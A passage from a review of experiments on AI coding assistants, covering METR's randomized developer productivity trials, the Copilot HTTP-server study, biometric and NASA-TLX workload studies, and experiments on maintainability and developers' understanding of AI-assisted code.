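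The 19% figure depends on a statistical adjustment. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but random assignment had given AI slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for that, and other reasonable methods of analysis also showed a slowdown. However, the trial included only 16 developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between them as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. Its 95% range runs from 55% less time to 193% more, and it puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. Much of the range's width presumably comes from the assumption borrowed from other fields, but it is still a good reason not to expect a 19% slowdown from the next group of developers.

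### Where the time went

Many developers recorded their screens as they worked. The researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds, then discarded recordings that were faulty or didn't match the hours the developer had reported. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the output. The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time, or 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, and waiting took 4%, or 5 minutes. These minutes alone don't explain the slowdown, because developers also saved some time on typing and searching.

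Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the solution himself.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other ten. Three of the five were that the AI's code was unreliable, that the projects were large and complicated, and that much of the knowledge needed to change them wasn't written down. For example, a developer may know that a strange-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, but that reason isn't in the code given to the model.

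The fourth is that the developers already knew how to do the work. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Some found it very useful on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. The comparisons between tasks split an already small sample, so the researchers call them suggestive.

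The fifth explanation is that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody had to use it, so they could have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they thought it was saving them a fifth of their time.

Some obvious objections to this result are weak. The developers mostly used the best models available at the time. Some had to get used to Cursor, but those who worked in similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. The researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, too few to affect the result much.

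It is less clear whether the developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, though this could be chance (*p* = .16) and longer code isn't necessarily better. If AI encouraged them to do a more thorough job, some of the extra time wasn't wasted. But if larger tasks explained the slowdown, the developers who said their tasks had grown should have slowed down more than the others, and they slowed down less.

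Even with the tools of early 2025, a migration might have gone better than these tasks did. The programmer may know the old program well but the new language or library much less, and these developers found AI most helpful with what they knew less well. The old program also preserves unusual cases that nobody documented.

### Good at predicting length, bad at predicting help

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

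A correlation measures whether longer forecasts go with longer tasks, but it doesn't detect an error that shifts every forecast by the same proportion. If a developer forecast 30, 60 and 90 minutes for three tasks that took 60, 120 and 180, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every forecast was half the actual time. So the developers could tell long tasks from short ones and still be wrong about whether AI lengthened or shortened them.

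It is more surprising that they didn't find out while working. They had recorded the hours themselves, and those hours showed the slowdown. But each developer had only about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without, and never did the same task both ways. Tasks also miss their forecasts for many reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that they typically miss by 50% in one direction or the other. The difference between the two averages would then typically be off by

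$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{7}} \approx 0.26,$$

or 26% of the forecast time. A real slowdown of 19% could easily disappear in that. The researchers could detect it because they had all 246 tasks, and even they only just could. An individual developer would have had to rely mostly on impressions, and three hours saved on Git hooks are probably easier to remember than ten extra minutes on each of a dozen other tasks.

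Outside experts made a larger mistake. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted time savings of 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Neither group had used Cursor on these projects, so their error can't have come from how the work felt. They probably relied on what they had read and on their experience of AI elsewhere.

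### What had changed by late 2025

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with the same basic design. By then, many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, some from smaller and younger projects, supplied more than 800 tasks.

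| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

For the returning developers, the same 100-minute task would now take 82 minutes with AI instead of 119. Better tools are the most obvious explanation for such a big change in well under a year, but only ten of the 16 developers came back, and they may not have been typical of the original group. Both intervals for the second trial also include no effect.

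METR (2026) considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls these data very weak evidence of how much because of a selection effect, meaning that the people or tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out.

### The work that never entered the trial

An increasing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and continuing to use AI. Those most convinced that AI helps them were therefore the most likely to decline to take part. The $50 rate was also a third of what the first trial had paid, which presumably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

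Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, seven would take 96 minutes each and three would take 30. AI would cut the total from 1,000 minutes to 762, a saving of 24%. If the developer submitted only the first seven tasks to the trial, the measured saving would be 4%.

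Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip required them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining tasks will make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made the hours harder to record. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and checks the result for 15 minutes. The task has taken an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would also have taken an hour by hand, the recorded saving is either zero or two thirds of the time, depending on which figure the developer records.

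Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it was, and METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound.

Developers' expectations are not a reliable basis for estimating the missing gains. Developers in the first trial were also confident that AI would speed them up, but it slowed them down. A strong wish to keep using AI may also reflect how much easier the work feels. But someone who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two can be far off and still save a lot of time.

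Completion times can also fail to reflect differences in the result. Some developers said that having AI affected how many tests or how much documentation they wrote for a task, or how good their code was. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately.

### Which tasks and developers gained most

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to look for differences hidden by the averages. It estimates a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the other tasks.

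This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help, even if they are wrong about how much. It also supports METR's suspicion about the tasks that developers withheld for the same reason. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, leaned towards one that produced a large difference, and gives no confidence intervals. Tasks on which someone can expect to save an hour are also longer than average, so length may explain part of the difference.

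The developer with the largest gain had an estimated speedup of 25%. TFD's model treats each person as a variation on the group, which pulls extreme individual results towards the average. This is sensible with so few tasks per person, but it could understate a truly exceptional gain.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing half would have resembled the cases where AI helped most. This raised the estimated overall speedup to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't present it as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher, because tasks like the one that takes two hours instead of 20 may be unlike any that developers submitted.

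### Comparing two models instead

METR has since run a trial in which nobody had to work without AI, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. They all had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an AI model) run faster. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks best suited to AI.

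Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a time saving of 45%.

The pilot compares two models, so it can't show how long the task would have taken without AI. Combining the 1.8 with the 18% from the earlier trial wouldn't make sense either, because the people and the work were different. Making a script run faster also suits AI unusually well, because each attempt produces a running time that shows whether it worked, much as good tests do in a migration.

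### The Copilot users who guessed too low

The best-known case of programmers underestimating AI predates all of METR's trials. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. They randomly selected 45 to have access to GitHub Copilot. They timed each participant from opening the task until the code first passed 12 tests, which participants could see. Pay ranged from $20 for taking over 150 minutes to $160 for finishing in under 30.

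In each group, 35 people finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. When the researchers asked how much Copilot had helped, the average answer was 35%.

Someone who took 71 minutes with Copilot and believed it had saved 35% of the time would expect the task to take 109 minutes without it, which is 52 minutes less than the other group needed. The researchers also describe the answers as productivity gains. If participants meant that they got 35% more done per hour, they would have expected only 96 minutes, so their estimates of the gain were too low on either reading.

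The size of the error is less certain. The confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, so the true value could be 35% or lower. Four participants, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes. The researchers say their result holds without those four, but removing them would lower the average without Copilot to 143 minutes at most, and the saving to about 50%. The clock also kept running during any breaks, which participants may not have counted when judging how long the work took.

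Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the result the most-repeated productivity number in the literature it collected, and finds that every later extension to a broader population produced a lower one. One example is Google's trial, whose designers started from the same server task but replaced it with one closer to their engineers' real work.

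### What might decide the direction of the gap

Participants in the Copilot trial who hadn't used the tool also estimated its benefit, after watching a one-minute video about it. Their average answer was 35% too. In both trials, then, people who had worked with AI gave nearly the same estimate as people who hadn't yet done so:

| | Copilot trial | METR's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without having done the work with AI | 35% gain | 24% less time |
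| Estimate after working with AI | 35% gain | 20% less time |
| Measured effect | 56% less time | 19% more time |

The estimates are fairly similar in the two trials, but the measured effects are 75 percentage points apart. The simplest explanation for the direction of the programmers' errors is that people expect AI to save them about a quarter or a third of their time, and a few hours or weeks of using it hardly change that expectation. They then underestimate AI when it helps a lot and overestimate it when it helps little or does harm. Two trials can't establish this as a general rule, especially since the first compares two groups of freelancers and the second compares the same developers before and after.

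Using Copilot apparently made the freelancers value it more but did not change how much time they thought it saved. When the researchers asked for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about its release, those who had used it answered $27 on average, and those who had only seen the video answered $17.

Developers may overestimate how much time AI saves because it makes the work feel easier. Some of METR's developers found working with AI less effortful even though it took longer, and many kept using Cursor. If people judge time partly by effort, an hour of reading suggestions and waiting for an agent may seem shorter than an hour of writing code. The researchers found only unclear evidence that developers had knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. This explanation also doesn't show why the experts overestimated the benefit, since they did none of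 the work.

The job advertisement for the Copilot trial could have pushed estimates down, because it said that the task should take about an hour at most. Participants with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, already over the advertised time, so they had little reason to suspect that those without it were taking more than two and a half hours. METR's developers had no outside figure, only their own forecasts.

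The amount of work left after the AI produces something that looks finished probably also matters. The freelancers were done when 12 visible tests passed, while METR's developers still had to bring the code up to their project's standards and get it past a reviewer. People who consider a task mostly done once a first version works will tend to forget the work that follows. Migrations can resemble either trial. A small library upgrade with good tests is like the server task, and a rewrite of an old business system is much more like the work on METR's large projects.

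These errors are large enough to affect how the savings that companies report should be interpreted. Google's engineers estimated that AI had halved the time for its identifier migrations. The real saving was about 11% if they overestimated by 39 percentage points, as METR's developers did, or about 71% if they underestimated by 21 points, as the Copilot users did. The estimate alone doesn't show which figure is closer.

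A team with a repetitive migration could find out by running its own randomised trial, and more easily than METR's developers could. If the team migrated 200 similar files, half of them with AI, and the scatter was 50% as before, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 7% instead of 26%. But the team would have to migrate 100 files without AI, which developers are increasingly reluctant to agree to.

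## Experiments on mental effort: questionnaires and body sensors

Some of METR's developers found work with AI less effortful even though it took them longer. If AI makes programming less tiring, that may be worth having even when it doesn't save time. But AI might also just replace typing with reading and leave people with as much to do as before. To find out, researchers have attached sensors to programmers and asked them to rate how demanding their work was. AI seems to make short coding exercises less demanding, but developers doing their normal jobs rated tasks with AI as more demanding than tasks without it.

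### What each signal can show

Body sensors record continuously while someone works, so they don't depend on memory or on how a person uses a rating scale. But they don't measure effort directly. They measure things that tend to change with effort, and that also change for other reasons:

| Signal | What researchers take as a sign of more effort | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG, from electrodes on the scalp) | Stronger theta waves (4–8 Hz) and weaker alpha waves (8–12 Hz) | Muscle and eye movements, electrical noise |
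| Eye movements | Longer pauses on one spot, fewer blinks | The kind of task, glances away from the screen |
| Skin conductance, which rises with sweat | A higher level | Stress, surprise, movement, surroundings |
| Heart-rate variability | Less variation between heartbeats | Emotion, movement, a loose wristband |
| NASA-TLX | Higher ratings | Memory, different uses of the scale |

To estimate effort from brain activity, researchers often divide theta wave power by alpha wave power, and a higher ratio suggests more effort. A lower ratio with AI is ambiguous because the programmer may have less to work out or may have stopped paying attention to code that needs checking.

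Blinks are even harder to interpret. People blink less when they read something demanding, but more during demanding physical or listening tasks.

One common measure of heart-rate variability, RMSSD, uses the intervals $t_1, \dots, t_n$ between successive heartbeats:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i)^2}.$$

Intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds between heartbeats differ by 50 and 60, which gives an RMSSD of about 55 milliseconds. Mental effort tends to lower RMSSD, but so does stress, and a programmer who has just found a serious mistake in the AI's code may be experiencing both.

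### Sensors on 60 students in Bari and Copenhagen

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements from 60 computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. They recorded skin conductance and heart rate only in Bari, because they had no wristbands for these measurements in Copenhagen. Most of the students used AI daily.

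Each student had 20 minutes for each of two Java tasks, one with ChatGPT beside the editor and one without. One task was to connect a phone to Wi-Fi or mobile data, and the other was to program a simple online shop. The researchers presented the tasks mainly as diagrams so that students couldn't just paste them into ChatGPT. They randomized the order of the tasks and of the conditions. The students used GPT-4o mini, a far weaker model than current ones.

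The tasks were too hard for the time available. Everyone used the full 20 minutes, and nobody produced a program that compiled and passed the researchers' tests, so the study has no measure of speed. The researchers scored how much of each solution was correct and sorted the scores into high and low.

They had registered four hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Body signals differ with and without AI | Partly supported: two of ten measures differed |
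| Experience changes how AI affects these signals | Not supported |
| Body signals are related to performance, with and without AI | Partly supported: the clearest link, for skin conductance, appeared only without AI |
| Ratings match performance differently with and without AI | Partly supported: only for physical demand |

With AI, the theta/alpha ratio was lower on the first task and the blink rate was higher on the second. No other measure differed. Both differences suggest less effort with AI, but neither appeared on both tasks.

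Burelli and colleagues report the brain result both for the whole sample and for the first task alone, which makes it look firmer than it is. Their whole-sample model allows the effect of AI to depend on the order of the tasks, so its main figure of −1.11 is the difference on the first task. For the second task, the model gives

$$-1.11 + 1.27 = +0.16,$$

or practically no difference. On the first task, moreover, the students with AI and the students without it were different people, so the comparison loses much of the benefit of having everyone work both ways. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons within each type of signal. If they had corrected across all ten measures, the brain result would have narrowly missed statistical significance, while the blink result would have survived.

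Experience made no detectable difference, but the researchers compared undergraduates with graduate students, who are much more alike than beginners and senior engineers.

Without AI, students with higher skin conductance early in the task tended to do better, while those with larger individual jumps in conductance tended to do worse. Neither pattern appeared when students used AI, perhaps because their results then depended partly on ChatGPT and less on how they were coping. These findings come from only 34 people, so they could easily change in a larger study.

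Oddly, students who found the task physically demanding did worse without AI, but there was no such relationship with AI. Perhaps the students were rating the amount of typing or the discomfort of wearing the equipment. Researchers often drop the physical demand question from studies of programming, as Weisz and colleagues did.

Students who gave higher ratings on the NASA-TLX performance scale also scored higher, with or without AI. Burelli and colleagues conclude that students could still judge their work accurately. But a high rating on the standard scale means failure, and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used the standard scale, students who thought they had done worse scored higher.

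The study also doesn't test whether the workload ratings were higher or lower with AI. The sensor readings suggest a modest reduction in effort, but we don't know whether the students noticed it.

### Short exercises at SAP

The German software company SAP has studied its own developers for longer and in more natural conditions. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, describe a four-day study of 22 developers at two offices in California. On the first and last days, the developers did six short exercises while the researchers recorded their screens, keyboards and mice. In between, they did their usual work, wearing wristbands and keeping a log of their tasks.

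The December 2025 paper covers the exercises and gives an initial analysis of the logs. In July 2026, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues repeated those results, added the developers' opinions and divided the logged tasks by type of work. A third paper, from September, analyses the wristband data. All three describe the same people, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

The exercises covered coding, debugging, documentation, unit tests, summaries and brainstorming. GitHub Copilot offered suggestions inside the code as well as a chat window, and developers could use either or both. The percentages below are conversions of the logarithmic estimates in the December paper:

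| Use of Copilot | NASA-TLX workload, compared with no Copilot | Time, compared with no Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the code only | 45% lower | 37% less |
| Chat only | 34% lower | 36% less |
| Both | 12% lower (not significant) | 20% less (not significant) |

These are large reductions, and the researchers advise developers to choose one way of using Copilot and stick with it. This doesn't really follow from the data, because the developers chose for themselves how to use it. A developer whose first suggestion solved the problem had no reason to open the chat window, while one whose first three suggestions failed probably opened it and so had a hard task recorded under "both". Switching may cause extra work, but it may just as well result from a task going badly.

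The estimated time savings are probably also too large, because the statistical model compares tasks as if they involved the same number of suggestions and prompts. This leaves out some of the time that using Copilot takes.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues let only half of the developers use Copilot in the first session. They found no significant difference in task times between the two groups or between the two sessions, so they combined the data. With about ten people in each group, they could easily have missed a real time saving, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the much larger savings in the table.

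The exercises took less than six minutes on average without Copilot, so there was little to read or check. The laptop also had a German keyboard, which these developers weren't used to. This probably made Copilot look somewhat better, because people who accept suggestions type less, although the researchers argue that the keyboard affected all conditions alike.

The type of exercise had a small overall effect on workload, but no other type differed significantly from coding. The researchers had hoped for this result, having chosen exercises of similar complexity.

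Copilot's chat also had three modes: one for asking questions, one for editing code, and an agent that could carry out a task in several steps. The default was "ask", but developers could switch. The researchers don't report workload separately for each mode, so the study can't show whether handing work to an agent is less tiring than asking questions.

### Everyday work at SAP

During their normal work, the developers logged 445 tasks and used AI for 120 of them. They rated the tasks with AI as more demanding but also more productive.

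Much of this difference could come from the kind of work. Developers used AI for 55% of development tasks but only 8% of meetings, messages and other collaboration, and they found development more demanding in general (4.57 on a seven-point scale, against 3.30 for collaboration). The July paper therefore compares development tasks only with one another:

| Development tasks | Without AI | With AI |
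|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1–7) | 4.14 | 4.72 |
| Productivity (1–6) | 3.72 | 3.93 |

The difference in load remained statistically significant (*p* = .008), but the difference in productivity did not (*p* = .28). The same paper gives an average productivity of 4.57 for all development tasks, which can't be right if the averages with and without AI are both below 4. The figure probably comes from the mental load ratings, where it also appears.

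Developers rated their mental load about the same whether they had found AI helpful (4.70) or not (4.88), though they felt more productive when it had helped.

*Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) also accounted for task length, this time across all types of work. Tasks with AI still scored about one point higher for mental load. Of the 11 wristband measures of heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, only one was significantly related to the ratings: people's skin temperature varied less during tasks they found demanding. This explained only 1.4% more of the variation in the ratings, and it may simply mean that people sit still when they concentrate.

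Another explanation for the higher load is that developers turned to AI when a task was difficult. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the developers said that they found AI most helpful for monotonous work. That isn't very strong evidence, since the same developers often used AI for debugging, which is rarely monotonous. They had also agreed to try to use AI for at least an hour a day, so they may have used it for some tasks that they would normally have done without it.

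Before the study, the developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort (an average of 3.59 out of 5). This could be consistent with their ratings of individual tasks, though the two seem to conflict, because a hard bug may take less effort with AI than without it and still take more effort than an easy change made by hand.

### Reading code and directing agents

While the students in Bari and Copenhagen wrote new code, the 20 students in the experiment by White and colleagues had to understand existing code, and AI seems to have made this harder. Their reactions to a vibration were 12.7% slower while they were reading with AI, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when AI was no longer available. These reactions showed a mental load that NASA-TLX did not detect.

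The effect may have lasted because some students hadn't read the code properly. About a quarter said they let the AI's explanations replace their own reading, so they might have had to work harder to answer the questions. Average quiz scores were almost the same, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, but many scores were near the maximum, so the quiz could have missed a difference.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Burelli and colleagues, since AI can take over much of the work of writing code but gives people who are reading code a second text to read and a conversation to manage. Checking a migrated program is more like reading code than writing it, so the finding by White and colleagues is probably more relevant to that part of the work.

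Workload also depends on the tool. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compares GitHub Copilot with cartokit, an editor in which people change the result directly instead of describing the change. On open-ended tasks, the average workload was 10.5 out of 20 with Copilot and 4.9 with cartokit. It was almost the same, at 5.0, when people could also give cartokit instructions in words. So describing a change to an AI can be much more work than making it directly, if the editor makes direct changes easy.

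There is less evidence about agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) reports that people looking for faults in coding agents had a lower workload with a purpose-built debugger, with the biggest differences in frustration and in how successful they felt. This suggests that an agent's work is less tiring to follow when people can see its steps. It doesn't show whether using an agent is less tiring than programming by hand, because the participants were debugging agents, not writing software with them.

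### Less effort or different effort

There is good evidence that AI changes what programmers spend their effort on. In METR's screen recordings, programmers using AI spent less time writing and searching, and more time prompting, reviewing and waiting. Burelli and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers using Copilot spent 22.4% of their time verifying its suggestions. One SAP developer noticed that just managing several windows, tools and tasks took considerable mental effort.

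Whether the total falls is harder to establish, because it depends on how long the work takes as well as how demanding it is. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{total effort} = \text{average effort per minute} \times \text{minutes worked}.$$

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and using AI makes each minute 10% more demanding. Total effort falls by 27% if AI cuts the time to 40 minutes, but rises by 10% if the task still takes 60 minutes.

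Most of the experiments measure workload but not the effort saved by finishing sooner. Burelli and colleagues gave everyone 20 minutes and Weisz and colleagues gave them 30, so nobody could save effort by finishing early. The September analysis of the SAP logs compares tasks of equal length, so it leaves out any benefit from making tasks shorter. Only the SAP exercises allowed both time and workload to fall. Both fell when developers used Copilot in just one way, but this comparison was the most affected by developers' own choices.

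AI probably lowers total effort on short, well-defined code that is quick to check. For longer work, the evidence fits a shift in effort from writing to checking better than it fits a clear reduction, though it doesn't rule out a reduction. A migration includes both kinds of work. Converting hundreds of simple methods with good tests should become less tiring, but comparing a complicated new program with the old one may not.

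None of these experiments measured the strain of waiting for the AI. This strain could matter a lot with agents that run for an hour, because the programmer may rest while waiting or may have to keep several other tasks in mind.

### Could less strain feel like more speed?

How hard a task feels is normally a useful clue to how long it took. In the SAP exercises, tasks took about 38% longer when the workload rating was one standard deviation higher. Programmers who judge their speed by their effort will therefore often be right, but they could be misled if AI makes the work easier without making it shorter.

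These experiments don't test whether this misled METR's developers, and the SAP logs contain a counterexample. Across all types of work, developers felt more productive on tasks with AI but also found those tasks more demanding, so the feeling of productivity can't have come from the work being easier.

Researchers could test whether less strain feels like more speed by timing each task and asking people immediately afterwards how hard it was and how long they thought it took. If it does, people should underestimate the time most on the AI tasks they found easiest.

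## Experiments on what remains: maintainable code and the developer's understanding

The experiments described so far ended when participants handed in their code. But a migrated program may stay in use for many years, and other people will have to change it as laws, products and libraries change. Tests against the old program show that the new one does the same things today, but not how hard it will be to add something next year or whether anyone on the team knows how it works.

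In one large recent experiment, developers found code that others had written with AI about as easy to extend as code written without it. In two smaller recent experiments, people knew the code they had produced with AI somewhat less well than code they had written themselves.

### Extending a stranger's code

Maintainability is how easily people can change a program. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having some developers add a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, then having other developers build on the result. Of the 151 people who completed a task, 95% were professionals.

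Phase 1 took place in late 2024 and produced 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. Developers who regularly used AI and liked it could choose any assistant, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. Their median completion time was 30.7% lower than that of developers without AI, a saving between those found in Google's trial and the Copilot trial. The estimated speedup for people who strongly agreed that they were habitual AI users is 55.9% in the paper's abstract and about 60% in its results section.

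In Phase 2, 75 new developers extended these solutions, for example by adding cost to the recipe search. None of them could use AI. Chance decided whether they received code from a developer who had used it:

| Result of Phase 2 | Building on code written with AI | Building on code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
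| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a commercial score that starts at 10 and falls for each of more than 25 patterns that make code hard to follow, such as methods with many branches. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes it. None of the four differences is statistically significant, so the experiment found no systematic advantage or disadvantage in inheriting AI-assisted code.

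In a further analysis, code was slightly healthier, by 0.10 points, when its original author was a habitual AI user. The author's skill in Java made a slightly bigger difference, at 0.16 points.

### How much this result rules out

Only Phase 2 supports a causal claim, because only its assignments were random. In Phase 1, participants worked the way they preferred, so the 30.7% may partly reflect differences between developers who like AI and those who don't.

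That choice also affects what Phase 2 can show. The random draw makes it fair to compare the two sets of code, but different kinds of people wrote them. The AI users included more Java beginners, for instance, which may have made their code worse and hidden a benefit of AI. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill in part of their analysis but couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups.

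The timing data are also imprecise, because about half of the participants didn't finish in one sitting. This made the recorded times unreliable, so the researchers replaced 67 of them with the participants' own estimates, which add a lot of noise.

The researchers wanted at least 128 people in Phase 2 and got 75, which was enough to detect only large effects. The median time was 37 minutes shorter for the AI-assisted code, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer. Since the other group took 173 minutes, the interval covers everything from about half the time to about a fifth longer. Code that takes a fifth longer to change would be expensive over ten years, and a trial of this size could easily have missed that difference. Only a third of the developers assigned to Phase 2 submitted a working solution, so anyone who gave up because the inherited code was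 too confusing is missing from the results.

CodeHealth is an average over the whole program, so it does not reflect how large the program has become. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500. Roughly 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large styling library, and the result had the second-highest score in Phase 1. The median AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for participants without AI. But four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660.

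Borg and colleagues consider this kind of bloat a greater danger than badly written files. They cite research by He and colleagues on 806 GitHub projects, in which adopting Cursor sped up development but also led to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-generated code in real projects, also found that quality problems often stay in the code. The results for small features are reassuring, but they don't show how years of adding AI-written code affect a codebase.

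### Questions about one's own code

One IBM participant had wondered whether AI helped them understand the program they were translating. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) investigated this kind of doubt with 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland.

Each participant did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with AI and one without, in random order. One task was to write a program from scratch, such as a gift list, and the other was usually to extend an existing one, such as the game Snake. The researchers scored each result out of 100 using a checklist of working features. The median score was 84 with AI and 35 without. When the researchers adjusted for the task, the person and other factors, the gain with AI was 43 points, with a confidence interval from 36 to 50. Participants also seemed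 to finish faster with AI, but this difference disappeared when only the first session was analyzed.

Participants then took an exam on their own code. The researchers had o1, an OpenAI model, write six to nine questions for each participant. Some were about which line did a particular job, and others were about how the program worked or why the participant had chosen an approach. Participants had 20 minutes and could look at their code, but they couldn't use AI or the web. The researchers removed trivial or meaningless questions and graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. They call the share of correct answers "code ownership". The term usually refers to long-term responsibility for code, but here it means being able to explain code you have just produced.

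The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 12.5% lower ability to answer technical questions. That figure is less precise than it sounds, because participants had between seven and eight valid questions on average, and 87.5% is seven out of eight, so the medians differ by a single question. The adjusted estimate is a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11), or less than half a question per person. The true loss may be somewhat larger, since many people without AI answered every question correctly and the exam could not measure any understanding beyond that.

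The loss in understanding was largest where AI had helped most. When master's students were asked to write a set of tests, those with AI typically completed everything but answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for those without it, though this comparison involves only about a dozen people. Among bachelor's students, the averages were 82% with AI and 85% without. For the researchers and professionals, the estimated effect was similar to that for the whole sample, but with only 22 people it was far from statistically significant.

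The people with AI also had much more working code to explain. Someone who can explain most of a nearly finished program may well understand more code in total than someone who has finished only a third of it and can explain all of that third. But a team has to maintain the whole program, including the parts nobody can explain.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding of code more practically than an exam that only asks people to talk about it. In their study, 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat, and both methods had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then secretly planted errors in the code, such as a number that was off by one, and asked participants to find them. They also gave participants a third method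 that was new to them.

| | Code written by hand | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors that people recognised from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People knew their AI-assisted code less well than code they had written alone, but much better than code written by a stranger. They evidently learned something about the code by prompting, checking and fitting the pieces together. Those who copied more of the AI's code, and who pasted the task description into the chat instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find the errors. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, and they may have taken longer because they were less interested in the task.

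The lost time was small compared with what AI had saved. Writing the method took 14 and a half minutes with AI and almost 25 without, a saving of about ten minutes. The search took 30 seconds longer, so about 20 such searches would use up the saving. The missed errors are a bigger worry. With four errors in each method, the difference is roughly one extra missed error for every three people, and a single error in a payroll system can do far more harm than losing ten minutes.

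Participants judged their own understanding fairly well. Those who rated it higher found errors faster, although 18 of the 33 who gave ratings saw no difference between the two methods. Some were knowingly careless. One stopped checking once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

### Why the results don't conflict

Everyone in Phase 2 of the recipe experiment was new to the code and couldn't ask the original developer about it, so how well that developer understood it made no difference to them. Code can be clear enough for a newcomer to change even if its author would struggle to explain it.

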